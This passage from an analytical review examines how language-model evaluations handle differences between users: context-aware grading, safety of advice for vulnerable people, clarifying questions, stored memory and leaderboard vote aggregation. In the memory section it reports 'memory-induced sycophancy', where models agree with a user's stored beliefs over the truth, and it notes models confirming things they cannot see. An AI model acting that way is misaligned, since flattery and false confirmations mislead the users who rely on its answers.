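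Adjustable weights would help someone trade accuracy against price, but they would not show how accuracy differs between users. Once a benchmark has averaged a score of 0.9 for one user and 0.2 for another, no choice of weights will recover the two scores. To get separate scores, the tester has to grade answers for particular users.

### Telling the grader who is asking

An underspecified request leaves out information needed to tell which answer would serve the user best. Malaviya and colleagues studied how common such requests are in benchmarks and whether supplying the missing information changes the results. They used GPT-4o to label 3,580 queries from five datasets, allowing more than one label per query. About 76% were open-ended ("Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?"), 27% closed-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete ("What is the best team in the league?") and 2% ambiguous. Three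 language models then classified each query by whether it needed more context, and all three classified 1,881 of them, just over half, as needing it.

For each of these queries, models wrote up to ten follow-up questions, such as "Do you have hypertension?", and several possible answers to each, such as "Yes". GPT-4o picked one answer to each question so that together the answers described a consistent user. In a check on 154 queries, most human reviewers considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic.

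The experiment had three settings. In the first, neither the model nor the grader received the context. This is the usual practice, called context-blind grading. In the second, only the grader received the context, and in the third, both did. The second and third settings are context-aware. Graders compared answers from three pairs of models. For each pair and setting, three people judged each of 100 examples, and five model judges covered the full set. The results for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash drew the most attention. The table gives each model's share of wins, and the rest are ties.

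| Who had the context | Human graders: GPT-4o / Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Grader only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Model and grader | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can reverse a ranking, and their results show this for both model judges and people, but under different conditions. When only the graders had the context, they compared answers the models had written without it. The model judges switched to preferring GPT-4o, while people still preferred Gemini. People switched only when the models also had the context and wrote new answers. This suggests that GPT-4o was better at using facts about the user, but it doesn't show that people judge a given answer differently once they know who asked. The human percentages also work out to only 40 wins to 33 for Gemini in the first setting, a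 lead that could easily be luck.

Some of the model judges' reversal may come from a change in their instructions rather than from the added context. Without context, they were asked which response was better, but with context, they had to check each follow-up answer against both responses and choose the response that incorporated more of the answers. Keeping the same instruction throughout would have separated the effect of the context from that of the instructions.

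Agreement between graders also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points for people and 3 to 11 for model judges. The measure was the share of judgments that matched the majority's, which is high even when graders choose at random. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, because at least two of them always agree, or 63% if "tie" were a third, equally likely choice. The human graders scored 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it, so even their best result isn't clearly better than chance. Five model judges choosing at random between two answers would average 69%. The real judges scored 64% to 73% without context and 75% to 81% with it, which is a more convincing rise.

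*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested five model judges on benchmarks including HealthBench and found that clearer rubrics made the judges agree more with each other but no more with people. A checklist of follow-up answers may have a similar effect because it gives every judge the same things to count.

Context changed the reasons graders gave. They cited style, tone or length in fewer of their explanations (a drop of 5 to 7 percentage points), and relevance and correctness in more.

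Malaviya and colleagues also tested which users a model's ordinary answers suit. GPT-4o wrote answers without any context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each would be to different users. It rated the answers as more relevant to people with a basic grasp of the topic than to experts, to Western users than to others, and to middle and high earners than to people on low incomes. On a small sample, its ratings tracked human ratings moderately well for age (a correlation of 0.65) and culture (0.53) but weakly for income (0.28), so the finding about income is the least reliable. If the pattern holds, a model's answers suit some kinds of users better by default, and a grader who has no context and pictures the same kind of user will not notice the bias.

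### Newer models, and questions that looked complete

All the models in that experiment are now old, and nobody seems to have rerun it on current ones. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. They studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They reversed the earlier experiment's approach by starting with complete questions and removing details.

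To find out what people leave out of their questions, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. In 176 cases, the researcher's final question included something missing from the first attempt. The missing detail was a limit such as a period or place in 45% of those cases, the right technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. They then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks, gave both versions to GPT-5.4 and two smaller agents, and graded every report against the complete question.

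Leaving even one limit or technical term out of a question usually lowered the scores significantly, while leaving out preferences mattered less. But the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly, so a user who forgot to mention a country could receive a well-sourced report about the wrong one. With vaguer questions, more of the agents' search terms came from neither the user nor any document they had read, which suggests that they were filling the gaps with assumptions from training.

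Some loss of marks was inevitable because the graders looked for details that the agent had never received. The experiment measures how well agents can guess those details, and they did not guess them very well. All the judges were models, and two of the three agents were small models made for research. GPT-5.4, the third, scored lower than those two on the complete questions but tended to lose fewer marks on the vague ones.

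Missing context also affects tests of plain fact. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), whose title is itself an underspecified question, used a language model to find such questions in popular question-answering benchmarks. The share of underspecified questions ranged from about 16% in TriviaQA to over half in FRAMES. Models scored better when the researchers rewrote these questions to be fully specified and kept the same reference answers, so some of the original errors came from failing to guess what the question's author meant rather than from a lack of knowledge.

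### The same advice, safe for one person and risky for another

An answer about coffee that doesn't suit the user usually does little harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) looks at health and money, where a poor match can do a lot of harm. It defines "user welfare safety" as how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances.

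Researchers collected about 2,700 Reddit posts and used models to rewrite those asking for advice as general questions without personal details, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. Two of the researchers chose six questions for each of eight themes. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant having several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles, and OpenAI's o3 model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each client.

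For a generic user, the answers averaged between 4.6 and 5.1, where 5 means "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers averaged between 2.8 and 3.2, where 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The drop was similar for all three models and in both fields. For clients with low vulnerability, the ratings rose slightly. Ratings made without knowing the user's situation therefore greatly overstated how safe the answers were for people with few resources, and slightly understated it for people with plenty.

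One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question is how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans, and the model's answer recommends a calorie deficit, weighing in once or twice a week and measuring the waist. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but for her it could trigger a relapse. The answer mentions a history of disordered eating only at the very end.

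The other published case is less persuasive. A delivery driver with two children earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model's first suggestion is to put the money in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues call this financially damaging because card debt costs over 20% a year and savings earn about 4%. At those rates, a month's delay would cost him around $47, and the model's next suggestion is to pay off any debt that charges more than 7% or 8%. Kempermann and colleagues make a stronger criticism when they object that terms like "CD ladder" could overwhelm him.

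The rating instructions may have produced part of the two-point fall. The instructions for rating specific clients said that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower than framework suggests" and that users with strong resources may score a point higher, while the generic version had no such rule. If the judge applied the deduction every time, the real fall would be about 0.8 to 1.2 points instead of 1.8 to 2.2. That is still a sizeable drop on a seven-point scale, and the anorexia case shows how it can happen, but "from 5 to 3" is best read as an upper estimate.

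Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that no doctor or financial adviser checked the judge's ratings. They point to the consistent pattern across models and fields as some evidence that the ratings are reliable, but a single judge with one set of instructions would also apply any bias it had consistently.

Other research is mixed on whether a model judge can be trusted with this job. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on whether requests were safe. When a request contained slang or events from after the judges' training, a short explanation improved their verdicts. But when the testers changed the definition of safety, for instance by declaring harmless information on a sensitive topic unsafe, the judges mostly kept to the standard they had learned in training. A client's profile is closer to a new fact than to a new standard,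 so o3 may well have used it properly. But if a hospital wants a judge to apply its own, stricter rules, writing them into the prompt may not be enough.

Judges also disagree about how well an answer fits its context. In 91% to 95% of cases in the main dataset of *ContextAdapt* (2026), three recent judges agreed on whether the outcome was correct, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.40 to 0.58.

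### If users explain themselves

Real people might not ask such bare questions. Someone recovering from anorexia, for example, might mention it. Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study to see how much such details would help. For each theme, they asked 100 regular users of language models which of 14 facts about themselves they would be most likely to mention, and asked ten professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. They then added one, three or five of the facts to each question.

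The two lists were surprisingly alike, sharing an average of 4.5 of the top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. Users seem to know what is relevant, at least when given a list. The study couldn't observe whether they would type that information unprompted.

With five facts about the user in the prompt, answers for highly vulnerable clients improved from "somewhat unsafe" to nearly "moderately safe". Kempermann and colleagues call the effect of disclosure minimal, which seems to understate their results. With the facts that professionals considered most relevant, the gap between the two kinds of rating fell by about half or more for financial advice (from 1.88 to 0.71 points for Gemini, for example) and by over a third for health advice. The gap seems to include differences in both directions, so random variation in the ratings would keep it above zero even if the prompt contained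 every relevant fact. The results suggest that disclosure helps considerably, more with financial than with health advice, but leaves some risk.

One remaining risk is that models don't always use what they know. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested models on requests that are harmless for most people but dangerous for a particular user. The models averaged only 18.6% for safety by that user's standard. These were earlier models, so the figure may be well out of date.

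*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) describes how seven models helped patients care for a wound at home. When the models had only the conversation to go on, an average of 68% of their replies contained an error. Adding the written procedure lowered this to 63%, and adding the aftercare handout lowered it to 55%. The procedure listed the next step, but only the patient could say whether the current one was finished. Models often replied as if it was, or confirmed things they couldn't see, with replies like "Yes, that is tape".

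### Do models ask when they should?

A model can ask about the user's situation before it answers. In the coffee example, if a quarter of users had high blood pressure, asking about it would raise the average value of the answer from 0.725 to 0.875, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user is less than 0.15 on the same scale. If only 5% had high blood pressure, the inconvenience would have to be less than 0.03. A good model would therefore ask in some cases and not in others, and a test that only counts questions can't measure whether it asked in the right ones.

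The models tested so far tend to ask for clarification too rarely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models a thousand factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a part that different actresses played in 1982, 1999 and 2014. Given only the question, even the models that asked most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. When asked whether the question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of those that were. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often.

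Su and Cardie take this to mean that models recognise the ambiguity but don't show it, and they suspect that training rewards direct answers. The first claim is open to doubt because most of the models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, and a model that calls nearly everything ambiguous will catch most real cases even if it can barely tell the two apart. The models were also old by the time of publication, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest.

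Newer agents behave similarly, though. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents given a question with missing details most often answered it with no sign of having noticed. Agents that did notice usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more marks than reports by agents that had noticed nothing. The likely explanation is that agents notice the worst gaps, where any guess would probably be wrong. A stated assumption may still be useful to a reader who can correct it, but a benchmark that grades only the first report gives no credit for that.

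Simply instructing a model to ask more doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing fact. They trained a model with two rewards instead. One depends on whether it asks when the question really is ambiguous. The other measures how much the user's reply helps:

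gain = log P(correct answer | question, reply) − log P(correct answer | question)

A separate, unchanging model supplies the probabilities. If the reply makes the correct answer no more likely, the gain is zero and the question wasted the user's time. This gain is similar to the 0.15 in the coffee example, but it measures progress towards one known answer instead of value to a user. It therefore works for requests that have a definite answer once the user has explained, but it can't be used to choose which questions to ask before writing a wedding toast.

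Testing how well a model asks clarifying questions requires someone to answer them. *When and What to Ask* (2026) adapts ordinary question sets by hiding part of each question. A model judge plays the user and reveals only what the tested model asks for. This is cheap and repeatable, but a simulated user always replies, never loses patience and never misunderstands.

Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) began *Towards Better Health Conversations* with interviews in which people discussed their own health problems with a chatbot. Eight out of ten preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. In the next round, the chatbot gave answers as well as asking questions, and only one person in ten replied directly to the questions. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions".

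For the main study, the researchers put the questions in one column and the current best answer in another. A total of 130 people used both this version and a standard Gemini model in random order, without knowing which was which. The new version asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the standard model. In a direct comparison, people found the new version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference on efficiency, ease of use or which system they would choose next time. This suggests that, for many people, the drawbacks of the extra questions roughly cancelled out the benefit.

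The two systems also differed in layout, so it is unclear how much of the preference was due to the questions. People also rated how the conversation felt, not whether the advice was right. Conversation lengths suggest that the benefit depends on the user's purpose. People asking about the cause of a symptom talked longer with the version that asked questions (5.0 turns against 3.3), while for other topics the difference was small enough to be chance.

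Asking is also only useful if the model asks about the right thing. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases in which a patient first describes a problem vaguely or plays it down. In 9 of 12 runs across three models, the model recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. When the models were told to take a proper history, this fell to 0 of 12, but they still didn't reliably draw out the fact that decided the case. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests models on whole consultations with simulated patients, also found that models often failed to cover past illnesses and allergies and tended not to follow up unclear replies.

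### When the model already knows you

Stored memory can sometimes save a chatbot from having to ask a question, but it covers only the user u, not the purpose p. If a chatbot recorded a user's high blood pressure in March, it can give the cautious answer in June without asking again. If the user is instead asking on behalf of a teenage daughter or for a quiz, the stored fact makes the answer worse.

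Several recent benchmarks test for this kind of mistake. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) report that irrelevant stored preferences often interfere with understanding what the user wants. A method that first reasons about whether a memory is relevant to the request worked better, fixing 80% of the bad cases they had seen in a large commercial assistant. *OP-Bench* (2026) attributes the problem to systems that retrieve too many memories and models that give them too much attention. It also found that memories made the tone of answers more approving.

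*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes "memory-induced sycophancy", in which a model that has stored a user's beliefs becomes more likely to agree with them than to tell the truth. The paper also examines leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. Giving the model memories sorted by topic, rather than in one long list, reduced leakage by 8.8% on average across seven models. The change adds almost no overhead, but most of the leakage remains.

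Context-aware grading can miss these failures or even reward them. A judge told to choose the response that uses more of the user's context, like those in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, would give credit for every stored fact the model included, relevant or not. An outside grader would also struggle to tell whether a reminder of someone's illness is thoughtful or intrusive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has users compare responses that draw on stored memories about them in different ways, then uses their choices to train a model to judge whether and how a memory should affect an answer.

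## How the preferences of many users become one ranking

The best-known leaderboard based on users' votes is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A user types any request and sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models. The user can vote for either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and Arena then reveals the models' names. The person who asked also grades the answers, so nobody has to imagine the user's context. But Arena still has to combine the votes of people who want different things.

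### From votes to ratings

The usual arithmetic comes from chess. In the Elo system, each model has a rating R, and the expected score of model A against model B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a model that leads by 400 points has an expected score of 0.91. After a vote, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, E is A's expected score, and K sets the size of the change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) uses a K of 32. If two models start at 1,000 points and A wins, A then moves to 1,016 and B to 984. If B wins the rematch, it gains 17.5 points because its expected score was 0.45. B ends up three points ahead, although each model has won once. Giving recent results more weight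 makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but less so for a model that stays the same after its release.

The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by using all the votes at once. It gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = β_A / (β_A + β_B)

A program then searches for the strengths that would make the recorded votes most likely. If A won 60 out of 100 votes against B and there were no other models, A's strength would be 1.5 times B's. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models as data-science agents from 2,038 votes, centres its scale on 1,500 and uses the same 400-point unit as chess. On such a scale, A's lead over B is 400 × log10(A's strength / B's strength), so winning 60% of votes gives a lead of about 70 points.

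Bradley–Terry can also rank two models that users have never compared directly, by using their results against the same other models. But it assumes that each model has one strength, which applies to every user and every request.

### How the mix of voters decides the winner

Suppose programmers prefer model X to model Y in 80% of their votes, and novelists do in 30% of theirs. If programmers cast a share g of all votes and novelists cast the rest, X wins a share of 0.8g + 0.3(1 − g), or 0.3 + 0.5g.

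| Votes from programmers / novelists | X's share of wins | X's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 80% | +241 |
| 60% / 40% | 60% | +70 |
| 40% / 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% / 80% | 40% | −70 |
| 0% / 100% | 30% | −147 |

The lead passes from X to Y although neither the models nor anyone's tastes have changed. On a voting site, the weight of each kind of user depends on how many of them vote. With a 60/40 mix, the leaderboard would understate X's advantage for programmers and rank the wrong model first for novelists. Collecting more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the 60%.

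Combining votes can also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose a tenth of users choose model X over model Y 99% of the time, and the rest choose X 44% of the time. X gets 49.5% of the votes and ranks below Y. But on the Elo scale, X leads by about 800 points among the small group and trails by about 42 among everyone else, so its average lead across all users is about 42 points.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) examines when votes can reveal the ranking of models by average value. Earlier research had shown that one vote per user can be too little, however many users there are, because a single vote for X might come from someone who nearly always prefers X or from someone who barely does. If the same user compares the same two models several times on the same task, a statistician can estimate how consistent that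 preference is. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows slowly as the gap between models shrinks, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/gap. Arena's data from January 2024 had little of this repetition, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The method also relies on consistency as a sign of value, but a user may always pick the answer with slightly better punctuation without caring much about punctuation.

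### Cycles, and what Arrow's theorem says about them

With three models, the votes may not produce an order at all. Suppose three equally large groups rank models X, Y and Z like this:

| Group | Favourite | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | X | Y | Z |
| Novelists | Y | Z | X |
| Students | Z | X | Y |

Programmers and students prefer X to Y, so X beats Y by two to one. Y beats Z by the same margin, and Z beats X. Each group's own ranking is consistent, but no model beats both of the others. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that when there are cycles, there may be no single order that agrees with every pairwise result. If every pair were compared equally often, Bradley–Terry would give all three models the same rating, because each wins half its votes. A reader could easily take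 the equal ratings to mean that users don't care which model they get.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't remove the difficulty entirely. Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. No such rule can handle every possible set of rankings and also meet these three conditions:

- If every voter puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
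- The order of X and Y depends only on how voters order those two.
- No single voter decides the whole ranking regardless of the others.

Bradley–Terry violates the condition that only votes about X and Y should settle their order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which model A wins about 60% of its votes against B and 60% against C, while B wins 88% against C. If each pair meets 100 times, A has 120 wins and B has 128, so Bradley–Terry puts B about 20 points ahead. Without C on the leaderboard, A would lead B by 70 points. A company could therefore change the order of two rivals' models by releasing a model of its own.

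Arrow's theorem shows that a rule must fail for some possible set of rankings, but that set may not resemble the rankings people actually have, so the theorem doesn't show that all leaderboards are arbitrary. For instance, if users differed only in their ideal answer length, and each preferred whichever answer was closer to it, majority votes would form no cycles. One model may also beat every other even when there is a cycle further down the list. Arrow's voters report only an order, so the theorem doesn't rule out ranking models by average value, if someone can measure value on a scale that is comparable between people.

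How common cycles are among real users is therefore a question for data. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in its model of random preferences, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. Real preferences are less random than that because most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. (Cycles can also arise when measures such as accuracy and speed "vote" in place of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, after searching every set of three among six measures.)

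Xing looked for cyclic patterns in 15,001 Arena votes between 32 models, excluding ties and pairs of models with few votes. If one strength per model were enough, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the log-odds of winning would sum to zero around any loop of models. About 4.2% of the variation didn't fit this rule, compared with an average of 2.5% when Xing simulated votes from a perfect Bradley–Terry model. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.008), but the effect is very small in practice. After correcting for noise, using a single scale loses roughly 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a fair coin toss.

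But Bradley–Terry can fit the pooled votes well even when users disagree. In the example of the programmers and novelists, it reproduces the pooled 60% perfectly but misdescribes both groups. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the assumption of one score per model fails for closely related models in Arena votes. Hidden differences between users could explain this. If two models share a chatty style, users' feelings about chattiness cancel out in a comparison between them, so votes depend more on quality. The same pattern could also arise if each voter finds similar answers easier to compare, and Arena's data can't separate the two explanations.

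### Do age, politics and ethnicity change the ranking?

Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers, so its data can't show how the ranking differs between groups of people. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, a leaderboard designed to measure these differences. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, and recruited them in 22 groups defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

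Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, which went to two unnamed AI models at once. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities, such as reasoning and communication style, and on the conversation overall. Petrova and colleagues used a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties and gives each AI model a general strength plus an adjustment for each age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. All three adjustments apply to a young Asian Democrat, so the researchers can estimate which of those traits goes with a preference. They then weighted the groups to match the census.

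Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the older group in both countries.

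Some of this movement must be noise. Petrova and colleagues say that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so a few votes could move one of them several places. They don't report in the main text how large the shifts would be if all groups had identical tastes. But all 22 groups had similar numbers of comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636, so noise should affect the figures for age and ethnicity about equally. Even if the whole 1.3-place shift for ethnicity were noise, noise would not easily explain the 2.8-place shift for age. The difference between age groups is probably real, while those for politics and ethnicity may be mostly noise.

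Even the shift for age is moderate. If a group's ranking were unrelated to the overall one, models would move about 9.3 places on average in a list of 28. An older person who chose by the overall ranking would usually get a model that people of the same age also rank highly.

### Does each user have a different ranking?

People of the same age can still disagree. Gârbacea and colleagues calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes each. They compared each personal ranking with the overall one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo and only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

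This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The votes date from 2023, so they concern models that almost nobody uses now. More importantly, users averaged 59 queries across 20 models. With two models per vote, each model appeared about six times per user. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a typical user never saw most of the pairs.

A rough calculation shows how much noise this could cause. Suppose all users had exactly the same tastes and the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, a plausible spread for a mixed field. Differences in quality would then make win rates vary by about 14 percentage points, and luck in six votes would make them vary by about 20. A personal ranking would correlate with the true one at only about 0.58 (14 divided by the square root of 14² + 20²), or about 0.4 for a user with 25 votes. An average of 0.43 is therefore not far below what one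 might see if everyone agreed.

The 0.04 is even harder to interpret as disagreement. Both rankings came from the same people and the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain why one method gives 0.43 and the other 0.04. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but with so few votes it is also more sensitive to chance. A model that has won all three of its votes has no finite Bradley–Terry strength, because a higher value always fits the votes better. Elo scores start at the same value and move in limited steps, so a short run of luck can't have such an extreme effect.

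Their statistical tests don't settle this either, because they check whether the average correlation differs from zero. A better test would simulate users who all share the overall preferences, give them as many votes as the real users, and check whether the real users' correlations are lower than the simulated users'.

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict personal rankings from the topics and style of a user's queries. Their predictions had less error than the average ranking did, by 35% with Elo and 12% with Bradley–Terry. If this held up, it would be good evidence of real differences between users, because differences due to chance can't be predicted. However, they measured the improvement on only 18 users and had chosen the design of their prediction models by how well it worked on those same users, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

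### Separating taste from luck

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how much tastes differ. It pools 128,317 English-language Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how widely tastes vary across all voters, rather than to rank models for each person. In its statistical model, the value of an answer depends on its accuracy (as rated by a model judge), its style, the model that wrote it and the request. Each user can weigh these factors differently, and a separate term accounts for chance in individual votes.

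Fradkin and colleagues' method can detect disagreement among users without knowing who cast which vote. Suppose half of users love tables and half hate them. On average, a table would make no difference to an answer's chance of winning. But when only one of two answers had a table, users would often vote based on the table instead of accuracy, so the more accurate answer would win less reliably than usual. The researchers used many patterns like this to estimate how much users' preferences differ on each feature.

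Accuracy mattered most overall. An average user would choose an answer rated 7 out of 10 for accuracy over one rated 3 in 73% of cases. But users varied a lot in the style they preferred. The average user slightly preferred an answer with a table, yet 42% of users preferred one without. About 46% disliked emoji, and 9% preferred shorter answers.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with this spread of tastes, choosing among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model for the average user, but 53% of the users had a different best model. Even so, users would lose little on average by following a single ranking. If each user got their own best model for every request, they would prefer its answers to Gemini's in 55% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no benefit. Among only the users whose best model wasn't Gemini, the figure is roughly 59%, or a lead of about 60 points.

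All these users are simulated, and the same statistical model that generated their tastes also judged their answers. The data also can't separate lasting tastes from moods. Someone who wants a long answer on Monday and a short one on Tuesday looks the same as two people who always want different things. If much of the variation comes from moods, fewer users have a lasting favourite that differs from the average user's.

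### Rankings for groups, requests and individuals

A leaderboard can show separate results for each group, as HUMAINE does. This would give the programmers and novelists the right answer, but it takes a lot of votes. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the error for a group that casts 4% of the votes is five times the error for the whole. The groups also have to be relevant to the reader. An employer who knows only that its staff vary in age would gain little from HUMAINE's results by age.

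Ranking models by type of request avoids collecting personal details. Programmers' tastes may differ from novelists' mainly because they ask for different things, and the same person may prefer one model for code and another for a short story. But in simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, a program that read each request and picked a model before seeing any answers did no better than always using Gemini, in large part because it predicted badly how each model would answer. The requests were also general ones from Arena, and the ten models were all fairly strong, so rankings by request could still be useful for specialised work.

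Personal rankings fit best in principle but are limited by the shortage of votes described above. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that learns each user's tastes from past votes and then assigns them one model. Users preferred its choice to Gemini in 51% of comparisons after ten votes and in 53% after 40. The service learns faster than a separate ranking for each user would because it starts from the spread of tastes in the whole population. It can therefore use one vote for an answer with a table to update its estimate of how much that user will like every model that tends to use tables.

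Much larger gains came from choosing among finished answers. A program given the user's tastes picked from answers by all ten models, and its picks won 65% of comparisons with a single answer from Gemini. When it picked from ten answers by Gemini alone, it still won 61%, so most of the benefit came from having several answers to choose from. Telling Gemini what the user liked did just as well, winning 68% on a smaller set of requests, although this fell to 61% if links in answers were worth nothing to users. Many people may therefore benefit more from adding an instruction such as "keep it short and don't use tables" than from finding the right leaderboard.

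### Maximal lotteries

A different remedy is to stop ranking the models. A maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory, gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random with those probabilities would on average do at least as well as any fixed opponent. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models.

The calculation starts with the margin M_ij for each pair, which is model i's wins against model j minus its losses, divided by the number of votes. Winning 60% of votes is a margin of 0.2. A computer then finds the probabilities p that make v as large as possible, subject to

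Σ_i p_i × M_ij ≥ v for every opponent j

with the probabilities adding up to 1. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The best possible v is always 0, meaning that no opponent has an advantage.

In the cycle of X, Y and Z, the lottery gives each model a probability of one third. A model that beats all the others gets a probability of one, so the lottery picks A in Xing's example, whereas Bradley–Terry ranks B first. Adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's probability between the two, so a company can't change its rivals' standing by releasing near-duplicates. The models with a probability above zero form a top set, which a company could offer to its users or choose from at random.

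Maximal lotteries still depend on the mix of voters. With 60% programmers and 40% novelists, the lottery always picks X, even though novelists prefer Y 70% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which protect the worst-served group. A setting called ρ controls how far the mix of voters can differ from the one in the data. At 0, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at 1, it allows for any mix, including all novelists. With ρ at 1, the lottery picks X 60% of the time and Y 40%. Each group would then prefer the lottery's choice to its own favourite in 38% of comparisons, counting two draws of the same model as half a win. If everyone got X, that figure would be 30% for novelists.

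If a company knows which users are programmers, it can do better than the robust lottery by giving programmers X and novelists Y. The lottery makes sense only when the company doesn't know this or has to offer everyone the same service.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, grouped by whether the user wrote in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary lottery put nearly all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. As ρ rose, probability moved to other strong models, including OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. On votes that the calculation hadn't used, the robust lotteries gave better results for the worst-served language group and slightly worse results for the best-served. The gap between win rates on used and unused votes also fell, from about 6% with the ordinary lottery to 2% with the robust ones, which suggests that the ordinary lottery had partly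 fitted noise.

The evidence that language groups have opposite preferences is weaker. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, if every vote went to the model its group prefers, two votes from different language groups would favor opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. But each group other than English cast only 5 to 30 votes on each of these pairs. The Chinese group, for example, cast five votes on Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a search for the most extreme ones would turn up apparent reversals by chance even if all the groups agreed.

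### The case for keeping one overall ranking

An overall ranking uses every vote, so it has the smallest random error, whereas many of the claimed differences between users rest on very few votes. People also lose fairly little by following it, according to the best estimate, in which even a perfect personal choice of model would win only 55% of comparisons with the overall favourite. Someone choosing a model for the first time, or for a large and varied group, has little other information to use.

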